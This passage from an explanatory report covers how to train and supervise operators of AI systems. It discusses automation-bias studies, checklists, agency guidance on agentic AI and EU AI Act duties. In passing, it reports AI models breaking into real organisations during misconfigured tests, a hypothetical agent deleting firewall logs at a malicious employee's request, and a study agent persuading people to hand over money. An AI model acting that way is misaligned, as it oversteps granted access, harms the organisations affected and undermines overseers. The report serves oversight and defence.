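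The on-screen cues helped physicians who had already taken a course, so the course had left room for improvement. Physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The case ratings also gave them new information, a second opinion from other AI models. Planted errors may be easier for those models to detect than ordinary ones, because the researchers altered only ChatGPT's suggestions. In normal use, several models may make the same mistake. A hospital should test the cues on real errors before relying on them.

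### Training compared with no training

The best-known early warning about brief instruction is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues released as a working paper in September 2023. They gave some consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4 and a short overview of it. On a task beyond the model's ability, the consultants who received the overview did worse. A journal published the study only in March 2026, according to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026). By then newer models had overtaken GPT-4, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It also tested a short overview, which is much less than a course.

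Puppart and Aru tested instruction directly with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. One group read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, which took 4.3 minutes on average. The others read only a short general introduction. Everyone then worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

| Students' decisions | Short introduction | Full text |
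|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong suggestion | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected a correct suggestion | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The text made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general. They rejected significantly more of its correct suggestions, and the small fall in accepted errors could easily be due to chance. Overall, they judged correctly whether to accept a suggestion 57 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for the other group. But the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. A 95 per cent interval for the change in accepted errors, calculated from the published averages, runs from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise.

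General suspicion costs more as AI systems improve. Suppose the bookkeeper behaves like these students, and the system is right on 900 of 1,000 invoices. At the earlier payoffs, she would earn $20.18 without the text but $14.95 after reading it, because she would redo so many correct entries by hand. She would earn more after reading the text only if the system got more than about 38 per cent of its entries wrong.

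Peters and Scharlau, psychologists in Germany, asked participants to classify geometric shapes with advice from an AI system, and deliberately made the advice worse during the experiment. Telling participants to be sceptical likewise did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*.

A longer course with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned why a language model can be wrong, then practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, checking the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out important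 information.

Pupils who had attended the workshop used 51.5 per cent of the incomplete prompts unchanged, compared with 66.7 per cent for pupils who had not. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the other pupils. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and their final answers were modestly better. Unlike the Estonian students, they did not become significantly more likely to reject good material, and both groups accepted most of the complete prompts.

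This is encouraging, but the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker than average, their absence made the workshop look more effective. The study also covers only the first two days after the lesson.

Two other randomised experiments measured effects related to safety, though neither tested whether people catch errors at work. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 141 people played a game in which they took the part of a language model in training, while another 133 watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to an AI agent that tried to get a charitable donation, obtain money for no stated reason or steer them to a particular hotel. The game reduced the agent's odds of success by 42 per cent. If the agent would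 otherwise persuade 50 people in 100, it would persuade about 37 after the game. However, two of the three requests were harmless, so resisting persuasion was not always a sign of better judgement.

In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested an animation and a set of images about using ChatGPT for health questions with Australian adults. On a five-point scale, people rated their intention to ask it riskier questions at 2.42 if they saw the animation, 2.69 if they saw the images, and 3.12 if they saw neither. Their intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change. Brief teaching can make people more selective about when they plan to use AI, but the study did not measure what they later did.

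### Whether AI literacy makes people overconfident

An operator who overestimates her own performance is likely to stop checking too early. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) found that people at every skill level overestimated how well they had done when they used ChatGPT, and that those with more AI literacy overestimated more (reported in Neuroscience News, *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*). The researchers did not find the Dunning-Kruger effect, the usual pattern in which the least skilled people overestimate themselves most.

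The study compares people who already differed in AI literacy, so it does not show that a course causes overconfidence. Confident people may take more interest in AI. When Puppart and Aru randomly assigned students to read about ChatGPT, the text had no significant effect on their confidence in their answers, although the sample was small.

Other comparisons between users suggest that AI knowledge helps. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study in which clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were extremely familiar with it. They also cite a 2023 study in which people who knew more about AI tended to accept wrong advice and reject correct advice less often. AI knowledge may therefore improve people's decisions about when to follow the AI while making them overrate the final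 result. These studies do not settle the question, because they measured different things in different people.

Wanting to be right does not prevent overconfidence either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately chose a model that was usually wrong on their questions. People answered 27 per cent of the questions correctly without the AI and 9 per cent with it. Paying for correct answers raised accuracy with the AI to 16 per cent, still well below what people achieved alone. Firms should therefore not expect bonuses for accurate work to solve the problem.

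A deployer cannot judge a course by asking trainees how much they learned, because self-assessment is unreliable. Fan and colleagues found that people rated their AI literacy higher after the game, but those ratings alone would not have shown whether they could resist the agent. The French pupils' accounts of their own AI use did not reliably predict how they behaved or how well they did.

An accounting firm can add a check on overconfidence to its planted-error test by asking the bookkeeper, before she sees her results, to estimate how many of the 20 errors she caught. If she says 18 but caught 12, she needs to know about the gap as well as the errors she missed. The firm can ask again after an AI course to see whether her estimates have become more accurate.

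### Two explanations, and how to test them

One explanation for these mixed results is that general courses help people use AI better but leave automation bias in place. The physician trials seem consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Trained physicians gained a great deal from GPT-4o and did worse when its advice was flawed, but the gain might have occurred without the course, and part of the loss came from no longer having good advice. The Estonian experiment supports only the claim that automation bias remains, since its text did not significantly reduce students' acceptance of errors and also led them to reject more good advice.

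The other explanation is that the courses were too short or too general. Four minutes of reading may well be too little, but 20 hours is less likely to be. Length cannot fully explain the results, because Puppart and Aru cite an experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

Other work also supports the idea that the courses were too general. In another experiment that Puppart and Aru cite, Chiang and Yin gave people a short text warning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, and this significantly reduced over-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes that AI literacy programmes could include reports on how a particular model is likely to behave, since ordinary users may not know what a benchmark score means for them. The traffic-light lessons described earlier taught people about one system's errors and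 also improved their accuracy. But the French workshop was general and still changed what pupils did, so practice in checking answers may matter as much as knowledge of a particular system.

A trial could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning physicians to four groups: no training, the 20-hour general course, a general course twice as long, or 20 hours of practice on the AI system's diagnostic errors. The table shows what each explanation predicts about how often the trained groups would reject wrong advice, compared with the untrained group.

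| Training | If training leaves automation bias in place | If courses are too short | If courses are too general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-hour general course | No clear improvement | Little improvement | Little improvement |
| 40-hour general course | No clear improvement | Clear improvement | Little improvement |
| 20 hours of practice on the system's own errors | No clear improvement | Little improvement | Clear improvement |

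Every physician should judge some cases with correct advice, some with wrong advice and some with none. The cases without advice would show how much of a drop in the score comes from losing good advice. The researchers should also count separately how often physicians accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, because a total score can hide a change in either.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the separate counts matter. The experiment tested different ways of presenting AI advice. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, and in about two-thirds of these cases the advice had been correct. Richer displays changed how often people followed the AI, but did not make them better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. A course could have the same effect and still raise the average score if the AI is usually right.

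Such a trial would have to be much larger than the three in Pakistan. If physicians varied as much as the Estonian students did, researchers would need about 130 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in accepted errors. The flawed-advice trial had 22 in each group.

The trial should then repeat the test on a new AI model without further teaching. Practice on the old system's errors would probably lose some of its value, and a general course should lose less. If physicians from the general course did better on the new model than those who had practised on the old one, that would be a good reason to teach AI literacy, even if the course made little difference in the first test. No experiment described here has tested this.

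A large deployer can test an AI literacy course itself without waiting for researchers. It can give the course to a randomly chosen half of its operators this month, have all of them take the same planted-error test, and then train the other half next month. Everyone still gets the training, and the firm can compare trained operators with untrained ones. A firm with three bookkeepers is too small for this, but it can still refuse to count a course certificate towards permission to work alone.

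## Writing checklists and standard procedures

A bookkeeper can pass every test on a new AI system and still forget, on a busy afternoon, to check that last night's backup worked. More training would not help much, because she already knows the step. A *checklist* is a short list that people go through at a set moment to confirm they have not missed anything important. The evidence that checklists prevent harm comes from aviation and surgery, so it applies only indirectly to AI operators, and the surgical studies have conflicting results.

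### Checklists and standard operating procedures

A *standard operating procedure* explains how to do a job from start to finish. The accounting firm's procedure for connecting an AI system to its ledger might run to six pages, with instructions for creating an account, setting its permissions and restoring a backup. New staff learn the job from it, and experienced staff look up the parts they rarely do. A checklist is for people who already know how to do the job, so it needs only one line for checking that someone has restored a backup today.

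The firm needs both the checklist and the six-page procedure. People would soon start skipping lines in a checklist that covered all six pages, and a newcomer with only the checklist would not know how to restore a backup.

The more steps a job has, the more likely a careful person is to forget one. Suppose the bookkeeper remembers each step 99 per cent of the time. She will miss at least one step in about 5 per cent of five-step jobs (1 − 0.99^5) and about 18 per cent of 20-step jobs. A more capable system often adds steps, because someone has to set its permissions and arrange a way to stop it. She may therefore miss more steps after an upgrade even though she is as careful as before.

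### The crash of the Model 299

*The Checklist* (Boyne, 2013) traces the modern checklist to a crash in 1935. Boeing had entered a prototype bomber, the Model 299, in a US Army competition. It had four engines to its rivals' two, and the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935* describes it as the largest aeroplane built until then. The pilot, Major Ployer Hill, was the Army Air Corps' chief test pilot. He had flown just under 60 types of aircraft, according to Flight Safety Australia's *One thing at a time*.

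On 30 October Hill took off from Wright Field in Ohio. His co-pilot, Donald Putt, later recalled that the nose kept rising and that Hill pushed the stick forward without effect. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed. Hill and Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower, died of their injuries. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*, a board of officers ruled out structural and engine failure and found that locked controls had made the aircraft impossible to fly. The crew had not released the gust locks, which hold the control surfaces still on the ground. The Army cancelled its order for 65 of the bombers and bought 133 smaller Douglas aircraft instead, according to Airman Magazine's *Airframe*.

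Pilots then wrote a list for taxiing, take-off, flight and landing that fitted on an index card and contained nothing they did not already know. According to the website Farnam Street's summary of the surgeon Atul Gawande's book *The Checklist Manifesto*, pilots went on to fly the Model 299 for 1.8 million miles without an accident. That record does not show how much the card helped, because there is no comparison with crews who flew without it, and pilots who knew how Hill had died would probably have checked the locks anyway.

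Hill was experienced, so he probably didn't lack skill, and releasing a lock takes very little skill. A different design could have prevented the error, for example by blocking the throttles until someone released the locks. A deployer should likewise have software enforce steps wherever possible and use the checklist for the rest.

### Two surgical studies with different results

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO) in eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams paused before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. At each pause they confirmed a few items aloud, such as the patient's identity, recent antibiotics and the number of sponges. Before the first cut, everyone also gave their name and role.

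Five years later, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied what happened when almost a whole province adopted checklists. They compared three months of operations before each hospital introduced its checklist with three months afterwards.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
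| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Statistically significant fall in deaths | Yes | No |

The Ontario study was large enough to show that a near halving of deaths is very unlikely, but not to rule out a smaller benefit. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. A 20 per cent fall would save about 14 lives in every 10,000 operations, which would be worthwhile for such a cheap measure.

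The difference may be because Ontario's teams did not use the checklist properly. The province required hospitals to report how often they used it, but did not require formal team training. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals had run an educational programme or made some other special effort, so a complete lack of preparation cannot explain the difference.

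Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the mandatory checklist in only 39 per cent of operations. Deaths fell only among patients whose teams had completed it. This seems to support the explanation, but teams may skip the list in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

Another possibility is that the 2009 study overstated the benefit. People often work better when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the results did not depend on whether a data collector was in the room, but the teams still knew about the project. Hospitals whose results improve are also more likely to publish them.

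The eight hospitals may also have had more room to improve. Before the checklist, only 34 per cent of their patients received all six basic safety measures that the researchers tracked. Three hospitals also changed where staff gave antibiotics, so the list was only part of the change. In one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent. The overall result remained significant without that hospital. In the four high-income hospitals, which are more like Ontario's, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

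Later research has not settled whether surgical checklists reduce deaths. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, describes a Scottish study that linked the checklist to a 36.6 per cent relative fall in deaths. Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so other measures may have contributed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, one of which covered 28 European countries and found no clear link between checklist use and deaths.

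Together, the studies suggest that a checklist can help when it changes what people do, and that handing one out may achieve little. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues (*Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists*, 2017) made the same assumption when they built a twelve-part programme to introduce the checklist in South Carolina. A deployer should therefore check whether its own list prevents errors, not just whether staff fill it in.

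### How to write a checklist for an AI system

A checklist's writer should first choose when people will pause to use it. The best times are just before steps that are hard to undo. For an AI agent, these are usually before it receives access, before it first changes something real, and before the team closes the job. The last pause matters because an agent that has finished its task may still have a working password.

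Each pause should have few items. The WHO list has about six per pause, and a similar number seems sensible for an AI system. An item should be on the list if people could plausibly forget it, forgetting it would do serious harm, and software cannot enforce it. General advice such as "use good judgement" belongs in training.

Each checklist item needs an answer that another person could check. Someone in a hurry can easily say yes to "Backup is fine", but it is harder to answer "Who restored the backup today, and did the totals match?" without having restored it. One person can read the items aloud while another shows the result, as surgical teams do.

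The checklist should name a person who can stop the work, and a deputy for when she is away. She needs the authority to stop it without asking the manager who wants the job finished, and the technical access to cut the agent off.

Finally, the firm should review the checklist whenever the model changes. It can print the model's name and version at the top, and tell staff not to start if these differ from what the system shows. The reviewer should identify what the new model can do that the old one could not, repeat the tests of its limits, and delete items that no longer matter. A supplier may change a model without changing its name, so the firm should also rerun a few fixed test cases each month.

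### What governments recommend for AI agents

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which the US agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is necessary before automating it.

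An organisation should give an agent little access and autonomy at first, then expand both as staff learn the agent's limits. It should keep evaluating the agent and reduce its access again if the agent fails. The agencies want every agent to have its own identity, the minimum permissions for its task, and credentials that expire when the job ends.

According to the guidance, people who supervise agents should be able to watch an agent's work live, interrupt it and reverse what it has done. People, not the agent, must decide in advance which actions need approval. The agencies' examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. If an agent asks to delete logs, the request should wait until a person has reviewed it. The organisation should also state who is responsible for the agent's mistakes.

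An imaginary case in the guidance shows why permissions matter as well as supervision. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs. If its account had been unable to change the logs, the deletion would have failed even if nobody had noticed that part of the request.

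The guidance contains more than 100 recommendations, too many to use directly as a checklist. The agencies offer it as expert advice and give no data on whether organisations that follow it have fewer incidents. They warn that AI agents can work faster than people can monitor them, but do not say how many agents or approvals one person can handle, so each deployer has to work that out.

### An example: giving an agent write access to a live database

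If the accounting firm wants an AI agent to correct 3,000 supplier addresses in its live database, it should first ask whether the agent needs to write to the database at all. The agent could put its corrections in a file, and an ordinary program could apply them after a bookkeeper has reviewed them. This would also fit the agencies' advice better, since a company's ledger is not a low-risk place to experiment.

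If the firm still needs direct access, perhaps because corrections arrive all day, it could use the checklist below. The list adapts the agencies' recommendations to this job, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Pause | Item | What the team must see |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent gets access | Scope | A written task that names the fields the agent may change; a trial change to another field fails |
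| | Credentials | An account for this job only, which expires tonight and cannot change its own permissions |
| | Backup | A copy restored today on a separate machine, with matching totals; the agent's account cannot reach the backup |
| | Isolation | Attempts from the agent's environment to open an outside website and the payroll database; both fail |
| | Stop procedure | A test run that the reviewer cuts off, with the time it took |
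| | Reviewer | The name of someone who knows the records, is free for the whole run and may stop it alone |
| Before the first live change | Trial run | The agent's changes on a copy of the database, 50 of them checked against known answers |
| | Approval | A trial deletion that waits for the reviewer |
| | Logs | A record of the trial run, stored where the agent cannot change it |
| Before the team closes the job | Result | The same number of changed records in the database as in the log |
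| | Access | An attempt to log in with the agent's account, which fails |
| | Surprises | A note of anything unexpected and the name of the person who will follow it up |

The team has to test isolation because a diagram or a settings page shows only the intended setup. In 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests. The team should run the isolation test from the agent's own environment, since an administrator's computer may have different restrictions.

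A backup needs a similar test, because the file may be incomplete or unreadable even if a program reports every night that it has saved the database. Restoring the file checks for this and also shows how long recovery would take. If that is nine hours, the firm may prefer to run the agent on a Friday evening.

The stop test helps the firm decide how fast the agent may work. If the agent changes 50 records a minute, and the reviewer needs two minutes to notice a problem and two more to stop the agent, it could damage 200 records. Limiting the agent to 10 changes a minute reduces that number to 40, but the job then takes five hours instead of one.

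The reviewer also needs a separate card for emergencies, because she will have no time to search a six-page procedure. It might have four steps:

1. Disable the agent's account. Do not rely on sending it a message to stop.
2. Save the logs.
3. Call the database administrator.
4. List the records the agent changed, and restore only those.

The last step protects other people's work, because restoring the whole database from the morning's backup would also erase everything staff had entered since.

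The full checklist might take an hour or two, which is reasonable for a one-off job. If the agent runs every day, the team can automate most of the tests and check by hand only what may have changed, such as who is reviewing. The team should go through the full list again whenever the model or permissions change.

### Box-ticking

People may tick an item without doing it, especially if the item has never revealed a problem or if managers reward a perfect record. A deployer that judges its teams by the share of checklists they complete may, like Ontario, get nearly perfect completion rates without clearly improving results.

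Staff are less likely to tick off a checklist item without doing the work if it asks them to record a result. For example, the team can write down the restored total and the time, and someone else can compare them with the database. A manager can also watch a few sessions without warning, or plant a fault, such as a test account with too much access, and see whether the team stops. If several teams miss the fault, the firm should look for problems in the checklist before blaming the staff, because the item may be badly worded or come when everyone is busy.

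### Approval fatigue

Someone who approves hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them, as some users of Anthropic's coding agent may have done. If they then approve a dangerous action, it can look as if someone had checked it.

As with sign-off by senior staff, the firm can require approval only for the actions that matter most. If only ten of an agent's 200 daily requests involve deletions, payments or changed bank details, the reviewer can spend three minutes on each and finish in half an hour. The agencies recommend sorting actions by how much harm they could do, how likely that harm is and whether anyone can reverse it.

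The other 190 actions go ahead without review, so the firm needs other controls, such as restricting the account's permissions and checking a daily sample. It must also define the categories precisely, and the dispute over Amazon's reported sign-off rule showed that this is difficult. An agent might change bank details by editing a spreadsheet that another program later imports, and a rule that covers only the database would miss this.

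The wording of a request also matters. A reviewer who is asked "Delete 412 supplier records, including 30 with unpaid invoices?" has a reason to look, but she would learn almost nothing from "Run script 14?"

### Rules that nobody remembers

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that many employees do not know their employer's rules on AI. Adobe's *Onboarding overload* surveyed 1,006 people in the United States who had started a new job within the past two years, and 38 per cent said their onboarding had included nothing on AI policy. Among those who did receive such information, 38 per cent said they had retained less than half of it, and 14 per cent said they had retained little or none. Adobe does not say whether that 14 per cent is also counted among those who retained less than half.

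Missing policies seem to be a bigger problem than complete forgetting. Of 100 new employees, 38 would have received no policies, and about nine of the other 62 would have remembered little or nothing of what they received.

The survey also suggests why people forget. New employees received an average of 13 documents in their first week and spent about 12 hours on them. More than half said their employer had put policies in writing but never explained them aloud. Forty-one per cent had signed or acknowledged a document without fully reading it, so a signature is poor evidence that an operator knows a rule.

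These figures rely on people's own estimates of how much they remembered, which Adobe did not test, and people may not notice what they have forgotten. Adobe also sells document-management software, so it has an interest in finding that onboarding paperwork is a problem. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Policies Aren't Retained During Onboarding, Survey Says*, points out that the survey does not show whether employees received an AI policy later.

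The trade publication IT Brew surveyed 241 IT professionals and reported the results in *More than one-third of IT pros aren’t confident employees know AI policies*. It found that 35 per cent had little or no confidence that employees who use AI knew the company's rules on AI and data security, and only 12 per cent were very confident. These are the opinions of IT staff, who may hear mainly about the colleagues who break the rules.

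Duncan Greatwood, the head of a security company, told IT Brew that employees forget an email in a day and a meeting in a week, and recommended repeating the rules regularly. His estimate is a rule of thumb, but a firm can easily test what its own staff remember. A month after announcing a rule, it could ask the bookkeepers whether they may give the AI system a customer's bank details, and what to do if the system asks for them. If several answer wrongly, the firm should shorten or reword the rule before sending another reminder.

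It can also rely less on memory by showing the rule when an operator needs it. Mike Toole, a security director, told IT Brew that companies need technical controls as well as policies and education. For example, the accounting firm's software could block bank details from leaving the network and explain why at that moment. The bookkeeper would then only need to remember the rules that software cannot enforce, such as when to call a supplier before trusting a letter about a new account number.

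## Meeting the training duties in laws and standards

The EU AI Act has the most direct training duties of the rules discussed here, but it sets no minimum hours or test and does not require new training whenever a model changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses on how manufacturers change medical AI, and Singapore has published guidance for organisations that use AI agents.

### A literacy duty for every deployer

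From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required suppliers (which the Act calls "providers") and deployers of any AI system to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. An accounting firm that uses a chatbot, for example, is a deployer. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, relaxed this duty. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

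Suppliers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operates AI systems for them, such as contractors. They must consider what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. They do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. So a firm that gives its bookkeeper a suitable course has probably met the duty, even if she later fails a test.

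The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives.

Article 4 does not mention updates, but it requires measures that suit the way staff use the system. If a system that only read invoices starts making payments, the firm would struggle to defend a course that covers only invoice reading.

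National authorities supervise most deployers, and each country sets its own penalties for breaching Article 4. The Commission's AI Office supervises most companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, and can fine them for breaching any provision of the Act that applies to them. A national authority still supervises an accounting firm that only buys such a system.

### Competent overseers for high-risk systems

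The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which fall into two main groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants and grading students. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Neither list includes reading invoices or paying suppliers, so the accounting firm has only the literacy duty.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, reject it and stop the system. Although this is a design rule, a deployer can use the list of abilities as an outline for an operator training course.

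Deployers have their own duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Training alone is therefore not enough. A recruiter may know exactly where a ranking system fails, but she lacks support if she has to process 300 applications in a seven-hour day, which leaves 84 seconds for each. She also lacks authority if she needs her manager's permission to depart from the ranking.

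Nobody has yet defined "necessary" in hours or test scores. The Commission's guidelines may do so, since the Omnibus added Article 26 to the articles they must cover. On a natural reading, overseers must be competent for as long as they do the job. So if a new version requires skills they lack, the deployer no longer meets the duty, even though Article 26 does not mention new versions.

Parliament and the Council postponed both articles because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. National authorities will enforce them in most cases. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is lower for smaller companies.

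### When an update counts as a substantial modification

Before a supplier may sell a high-risk system, it must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. It has to repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. An update counts as one if it meets both of these conditions:

- The first assessment did not foresee or plan for the change.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters its intended purpose.

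In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably count as a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. Whoever makes such a modification may take over the supplier's legal duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's.

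The answer is less clear if the supplier only replaces the language model with a newer one, because even when this significantly changes the system's accuracy, the answer depends on which changes the first assessment covered. A supplier can therefore reduce the number of later assessments by planning for a wide range of changes at the start. The research centre that published Schnurr's paper received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have a stake in how broadly regulators read the rule. The paper raises unsettled questions rather than arguing for one reading throughout.

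Article 14 is one of the high-risk requirements, so a capability jump could be a substantial modification because of its effect on oversight. Suppose a new version takes ten seconds to complete a task that used to take ten minutes, and its overseer can no longer stop it in time. The supplier would struggle to argue that the change did not affect compliance with Article 14.

But the test concerns the product and not the people who use it, so a permitted update can still disrupt their habits, as in Ferrario and Hatherley's stroke example. Conversely, a change that needs a new assessment may make no difference to what operators do.

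A deployer can also enter the high-risk category without any technical change. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose AI system becomes the supplier of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose. Schnurr finds the case less clear when HR staff use an office assistant to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves. Classification is harder still with agents, because an agent might begin to contribute to hiring decisions even though nobody deployed it for that.

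The Omnibus requires the original supplier to disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes to a company that takes over its duties. Trainers could base lessons directly on this information. However, a supplier can avoid the obligation by clearly stating that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

### Rules outside the EU

The FDA uses a *predetermined change control plan* for medical AI. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, its two main parts are a list of the model changes the manufacturer expects to make and the methods it will use to keep the device safe and effective while making them. The manufacturer also monitors how the device performs in real use.

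This resembles the EU's exception for planned changes, and it has the same gap for operators. The plan can establish that a new version is acceptable as a device, but a hospital still has to find out whether its own doctors can work with it.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new edition adds case studies and best practices on automation bias, agents bought from other companies and systems in which several agents work together. The framework is guidance, so an organisation can depart from it without breaking a law. Because the authority revised it after four months, course designers have reason to check for a newer edition before they build a course on it.

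Deployers may need to consult other texts. In the United States, these include the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, whose item MAP 3.4 deals with operator proficiency, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must do what | What counts as enough | Effect of a new version | Enforcement and date |
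|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Suppliers and deployers support AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI for them | Measures suited to the people and the use; no guaranteed level | No automatic retraining, but the measures must still suit the use | Mostly national authorities; duty since February 2025, softened on 27 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers design high-risk systems that people can oversee | Overseers can understand, reject and stop the system | New assessment after a substantial modification | Mostly national authorities; 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
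| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers appoint competent, trained overseers for high-risk systems | "Necessary" competence, training, authority and support; no set hours or test | No automatic retraining, but overseers must be competent on the version they use | Mostly national authorities; 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| FDA change control plan | Manufacturers plan and control changes to medical AI | Changes that follow the plan | The plan governs the device, and the hospital must judge its own staff's readiness | FDA; once it has authorised a device's plan |
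| Singapore's framework for agents | Organisations manage the risks of agents, including automation bias | Guidance without a legal pass mark | Each organisation decides | Not a binding law; January 2026, updated in May 2026 |

### A hospital replaces its diagnostic assistant

Suppose a hospital in the EU uses an AI assistant that reads scans and patient records and suggests diagnoses. The supplier then releases a much more capable version that recognises more diseases, writes longer explanations and can order follow-up tests itself.

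Diagnostic software like this is normally a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which makes it a high-risk system under Annex I. The hospital should not assume that its product is an exception. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports that in draft guidelines published in June 2026, the Commission interprets the high-risk test broadly and includes more AI systems in regulated products than businesses may have expected.

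The literacy duty applies to the hospital already. Whether Article 26 applies depends on when the supplier first put this version on the EU market:

- **Before 2 August 2028.** The version stays outside the high-risk rules, even after that date, until its design changes significantly. This also holds for a hospital that buys its copy later, because the date of the first sale is what counts.
- **On or after 2 August 2028.** The high-risk rules apply from the hospital's first day with it.

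If the hospital is still using an exempt version in 2029 and then upgrades to one with a significantly different design, the law will require it to appoint trained overseers. The rule also gives suppliers a reason to release new versions before the deadline. Suppliers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A public hospital should ask its national authority whether this applies to it.

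By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also decide which of the Act's requirements to limit for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital cannot expect medical-device law to release it from the duty to train its overseers.

Once the high-risk rules apply, the supplier has to decide whether each later update is a substantial modification. The hospital has to decide separately what its doctors need to learn. The last column below is based on the earlier advice about matching training to the change, not on a legal requirement.

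| Change | Substantial modification? | What doctors need |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model on newer patients, as it had planned | Probably not | Practice on the groups of patients whose results have changed |
| The supplier installs a new underlying model for the same task | Only if the first assessment did not plan for it and it affects compliance | A trial without training, then practice on the errors it reveals |
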